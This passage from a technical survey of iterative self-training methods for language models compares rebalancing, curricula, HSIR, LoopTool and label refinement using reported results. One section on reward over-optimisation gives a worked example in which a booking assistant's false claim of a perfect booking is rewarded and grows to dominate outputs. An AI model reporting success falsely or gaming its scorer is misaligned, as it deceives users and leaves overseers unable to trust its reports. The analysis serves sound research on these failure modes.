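*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) measured this over five rounds in models that answer maths questions about images. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer. The original 7,980 problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level supplied 51.1 per cent of the successful solutions and the hardest almost none. With each round, problems that the model always solved took up more of the training data.

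The solutions also became shorter, most of all for the hardest problems. These had the longest solutions in the first round, but by the fifth their average length had fallen by 56.5 per cent to 136 tokens, the shortest of any level. A model trained mainly on short answers to easy questions seems to give short answers to questions that need longer ones.

More attempts per problem didn't solve this. In the first round, a model trained with 16 attempts scored 3.89 points higher than one trained with four. By the fifth round it scored 0.39 points lower.

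Guo and colleagues tested four ways to rebalance the data:

- Clipping keeps at most four correct solutions per problem.
- Padding repeats the solutions to harder problems until every solved problem appears equally often.
- Adaptive resampling gives each problem one extra attempt for every failure.
- Guided resampling starts new attempts from partway through a successful solution.

These are the average scores on three test sets after five rounds, with 16 attempts per problem:

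| Method | Qwen2-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.2 | 41.7 |
| Ordinary loop | 41.4 | 49.6 |
| Clipping | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| Padding | 42.3 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive resampling | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| Guided resampling | 43.9 | 50.0 |

The best method for each model increased the total gain by a little over a quarter. But the best method wasn't the same for both, and two of the four methods left InternVL performing worse than the ordinary loop did. Padding is the easiest to add to an existing project and helped both models, though repeating a few solutions many times could encourage memorisation.

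Another of their experiments shows that part of the gain from running several rounds comes from having more samples. Training InternVL on 40 attempts per problem, all drawn from the original model, raised its average from 41.7 to 48.1. Drawing eight attempts in each of five rounds and combining them raised it to 49.7, so the single batch achieved about 80 per cent of the gain. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that filtered fine-tuning on a single batch of 30 attempts per question achieved 68 per cent of the gain from three rounds of ten attempts.

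Zhong and colleagues' method, HSIR, recovers training examples from failed attempts at hard questions. A model sometimes reaches the right answer midway through its reasoning and then abandons it. HSIR searches failed attempts for such a point, cuts the reasoning there and prompts the model for an answer. It adds the correct results to the training data. A second step uses the model's internal activations to detect repetitive reasoning and removes the most repetitive solutions.

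The table shows average accuracy over the three model sizes and both subjects, starting from 62.45 per cent:

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 |
| HSIR with SFT | 69.16 | 70.68 | 71.33 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 66.43 | 67.96 | 68.00 |
| HSIR with DPO | 70.86 | 72.16 | 73.35 |

HSIR raised the final DPO result by more than five points, but the first round still brought 77 per cent of the gain. In a one-round test on the smallest model, rescuing failed attempts helped more on the medical questions, while removing repetition helped more on the easier maths. This fits the diagnosis that hard questions lack examples. However, the rescue step requires the right answer in advance, and it can't help with a question if no attempt comes near that answer.

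Ordinary DPO did some damage that the averages don't show. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the medical questions rose from 62.5 to 64.3 per cent in the first round, then fell to 60.6 by the third. When a model of the same size was trained only on school maths, its accuracy on medical questions fell from 52.6 per cent after one round of DPO to 41.3 after three. With HSIR it stayed at about 53.5. A model can therefore stop improving at the task it is trained on while its other skills continue to decline, and developers will notice only if they test those skills.

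### When easy-to-hard training helps

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain both the early progress of filtered fine-tuning and its limit. They derive a minimum success rate that one round can guarantee with high probability. Leaving out a small correction for chance, it is

$$F(x) \approx 1 - \gamma - \frac{A}{\sqrt{n x}}$$

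Here $x$ is the current success rate and $n$ is the number of questions per round, so $nx$ is roughly the number of solutions that pass the filter. The term $\gamma$ is the share of questions that the model solves far less often than its average, and $A$ is a constant that depends on the model and the desired certainty. A better model produces more training examples, which make the next model better. But the last term never reaches zero with a finite number of questions, and more rounds do not reduce $\gamma$.

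As an invented example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.05 and $A/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.2. If a model starts with a success rate of 50 per cent, its guaranteed rate rises to 66.7, 70.5 and 71.2 per cent over three rounds and levels off just above 71. If it starts at 4 per cent, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. If it starts at 85 per cent, the formula gives 73 per cent, so the theory doesn't rule out training making the model worse. With four times as many questions per round, the guarantee levels off at 84 per cent instead of 71. A real model can do better than its guarantee.

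The experiments show the same pattern. On the easier problems in a set of school-level maths, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Before, % | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.0 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

The strongest model had almost nothing to learn from these problems and got slightly worse. On a different set, whether Qwen3 8B improved depended on the amount of data. Its score fell from 27.5 to 23.5 per cent after three rounds with 600 questions each, but rose to 30.7 per cent with 2,400 questions per round. Using sixteen attempts per question instead of one raised it to 32.9 per cent.

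If a loop works best on tasks of moderate difficulty, it makes sense to move to harder tasks as the model improves. Liu and colleagues compared this easy-to-hard curriculum with training on the same mixture in every round. Their theory favours the curriculum under four conditions:

- The model already succeeds reasonably often at the start.
- Each round contains enough questions.
- The steps in difficulty are moderate.
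- The size of those steps is predictable.

In tests on finding the shortest path through a network, the curriculum usually began to give better results once each round had between 2,000 and 3,000 questions.

A strict curriculum uses only easy problems in the first round, medium in the second and hard in the third. In tests with Qwen3 8B on ten kinds of maths problem, it beat the fixed mixture on six kinds and lost on four, with results ranging from a gain of 10.6 points to a loss of 6.6. A softer version drew about 73 per cent of each round's problems from the scheduled level and the rest from the other two. It improved results on nine of the ten kinds, although some gains were tiny. Keeping some problems of every difficulty in each round is therefore the safer choice.

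### The same tasks come round again

A curriculum still runs out if nobody adds tasks to it. Song and colleagues attributed ETO's decline to reused tasks but did not run a comparison with new ones. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) came close to that comparison in *LoopTool*. They trained Qwen3-8B to make tool calls, such as querying a database with the right arguments, and generated new data between rounds, but they used GRPO rather than SFT or DPO.

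After each round, the model attempts its training tasks again. When its answer differs from the reference answer, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judges which of the two is wrong. If the reference is wrong, the model's answer replaces it. Each confirmed failure becomes the template for four new tasks with the same difficulty in a different setting. The next round combines these new tasks with the failures, tasks the model solved with low confidence, and some unused tasks from the original set. Every round has 18,304 examples, so later rounds don't benefit from more data.

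On a benchmark of tool calls, the model's score rose from 66.3 per cent to 71.2, 73.0, 74.3 and 74.9 over four rounds. When Zhang and colleagues trained it for the same number of steps on the original tasks alone, its score stopped improving by the second round and fell after the third. New data prevented the decline, but the gains still shrank to 0.6 points by the last round.

Removing parts of the method shows that new tasks were only half the story:

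| Version | Round 2, % | Round 3, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.00 | 74.34 |
| Repeats failed tasks instead of creating new ones | 72.38 | 73.43 |
| Neither repeats nor new tasks | 71.50 | 73.12 |
| No correction of reference answers | 71.30 | 72.61 |

New variations beat repetition by only 0.6 and 0.9 points. Skipping the correction step lowered the score by about 1.7 points in each round, more than any other change in the table. An uncorrected error does extra damage in this loop because it causes a correct answer to be scored as a failure and then serves as the template for four more tasks. The comparison with fixed data therefore measures the combined effect of new tasks and more accurate scores.

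### The scorer is wrong

With an imperfect scorer, a loop can pass its best point while the reported score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and the variance formula extends to it. Let $s$ be the score used in training and $r$ the true value of an output. Reweighting by the score changes the average true value at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r, s)$$

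The covariance is positive as long as higher-scoring outputs tend to be better. Selection gradually removes the differences between good and bad outputs that the scorer judges correctly, so the differences that remain are increasingly ones it misjudges. Once the covariance turns negative, further training makes the outputs worse. The average score still rises, because its rate of change is a variance, which can't be negative.

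Suppose that out of 1,000 replies from a booking assistant, 500 fail and score 0, 499 succeed and score 1, and one falsely announces a perfect booking. The simulated customer gives the false reply 1.5. With $\beta = 0.5$ and ideal rounds, the shares change as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes, % | 49.9 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 55.3 |
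| False announcements, % | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 9.9 | 44.7 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.22 |

A flaw that affects one reply in a thousand is almost invisible at the start and in the best round. It dominates only after the ordinary failures have gone. Similarly, the behaviour of the chatbot trained on simulated users' approval worsened as its ratings rose.

Early experiments studied over-optimisation in learned reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while the true score improves for a while and then often falls. To measure this without paying people, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its choices. They fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with the curve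 $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. Larger reward models and more reward-model training data reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

Those experiments kept the scorer fixed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the scorer in each of four rounds on new comparisons of the latest model's outputs. A gold model again made the comparisons in place of people. The new comparisons expose the weaknesses in the scorer that the model exploited in the previous round. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and combining the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest. But for most versions of the method, the gains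 became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also found that models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting from the SFT model was more reliable but limited how far each round could optimise the model. They used PPO and a 410-million-parameter policy, so the exact timing may not hold for larger models or for DPO. The advice to keep old comparisons and update the scorer should apply more widely, though it depends on the new comparisons being accurate.

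### Repairing the data instead of training on the comparisons

When the only comparisons available are inaccurate, DPO may be the wrong way to use them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this with supervisors that often make mistakes. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the maths solutions used for SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model, and another small model judged the comparisons used for DPO. Other experiments covered larger models, and tasks such as writing database queries and responding safely to instructions.

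SFT on flawed solutions worked fairly well. The larger model outperformed those solutions, though it did far worse than when it was trained on correct ones. Several rounds of DPO then produced little or no further gain, and sometimes a loss. DPO did improve the same model when Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons with correct ones.

Choosing $\beta$ was difficult. A model that has learned errors from bad examples needs a small $\beta$ so that it can change a lot, but a small $\beta$ also lets it learn the mistakes in the comparisons. A large $\beta$ protects against those mistakes, but it also prevents the changes the model needs. Smaller values worked better when the comparisons were correct, but only a narrow range of fairly large values helped at all when the comparisons were unreliable.

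Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to improve the SFT data:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to choose between each old answer and its proposed replacement.
4. Replace up to 15 per cent of the examples with preferred new answers, then train a fresh model on the whole set.

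Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat the errors in its own training examples. Starting afresh also helps, since the last model's mistakes aren't carried over to the new one.

This beat DPO in all four settings with simulated supervisors, and the accuracy of the maths examples rose steadily over the rounds. Ye and colleagues argue that the data will improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. The proposals must also be reasonably good. If 60 per cent of the proposals that affect correctness would replace a right answer with a wrong one, a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time introduces as many errors as it fixes. The judge's comparisons are still essential, since replacing examples without them lowered performance.

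In a smaller study, real people had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One person described a random forest, a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, label refinement improved the model faster and more consistently than DPO. DPO with a small $\beta$ improved the model quickly and then levelled off. People chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so label refinement may level off too.

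The results suggest checking both the scorer and the SFT examples before choosing a training method for simulation feedback. Ye and colleagues found that when both were reliable, DPO worked well and label refinement was unnecessary. When the comparisons were reliable but the examples were not, DPO still helped, but label refinement improved the model more with the same amount of feedback. A simulated student that responds to good and bad advice in much the same way is more like the unreliable judge in their study. *LoopTool*'s correction step uses the same principle as label refinement, although Zhang and colleagues combined it with GRPO.

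### What online reinforcement learning changes

Online training addresses some of these problems better than others. It draws new outputs as the model changes, so its comparisons don't become outdated as a stored batch of DPO pairs does. It also weights easy and hard tasks more evenly. Suppose a model solves one task in nine out of ten attempts and another in one out of ten. Filtered fine-tuning gets nine examples from the first task and one from the second. Pairing each success with a failure, as Zhong and colleagues do for DPO, gives the same nine-to-one split. In GRPO, the absolute weights on the ten attempts add up to the same total for both tasks.

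GRPO also runs out of informative samples, because tasks that the model always or never solves still contribute nothing to training. The variance formula applies to any method that pursues the same objective, whether it trains in large rounds or continually. Sampling new outputs also doesn't create new tasks. The comparison run in *LoopTool* used GRPO throughout on fixed data and still levelled off by the second round.

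Zhong and colleagues compared GRPO, filtered fine-tuning and DPO from the same starting models. GRPO reached an average accuracy of 69.17 per cent, slightly below three rounds of filtered fine-tuning at 69.73 and slightly above ordinary DPO at 68.00. A reward for less repetitive reasoning raised the GRPO result to 70.71, still below the 73.35 per cent that DPO achieved with HSIR's better-chosen data. In other projects, such as the drug-design tasks, GRPO improved results a lot after SFT, so the ranking depends on the task and on how well the developers prepare the data for each method.

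A faulty scorer is still a problem under any of these methods. Continual sampling may make the problem worse, judging by PPO's results with immediate ratings in the simulated shop.
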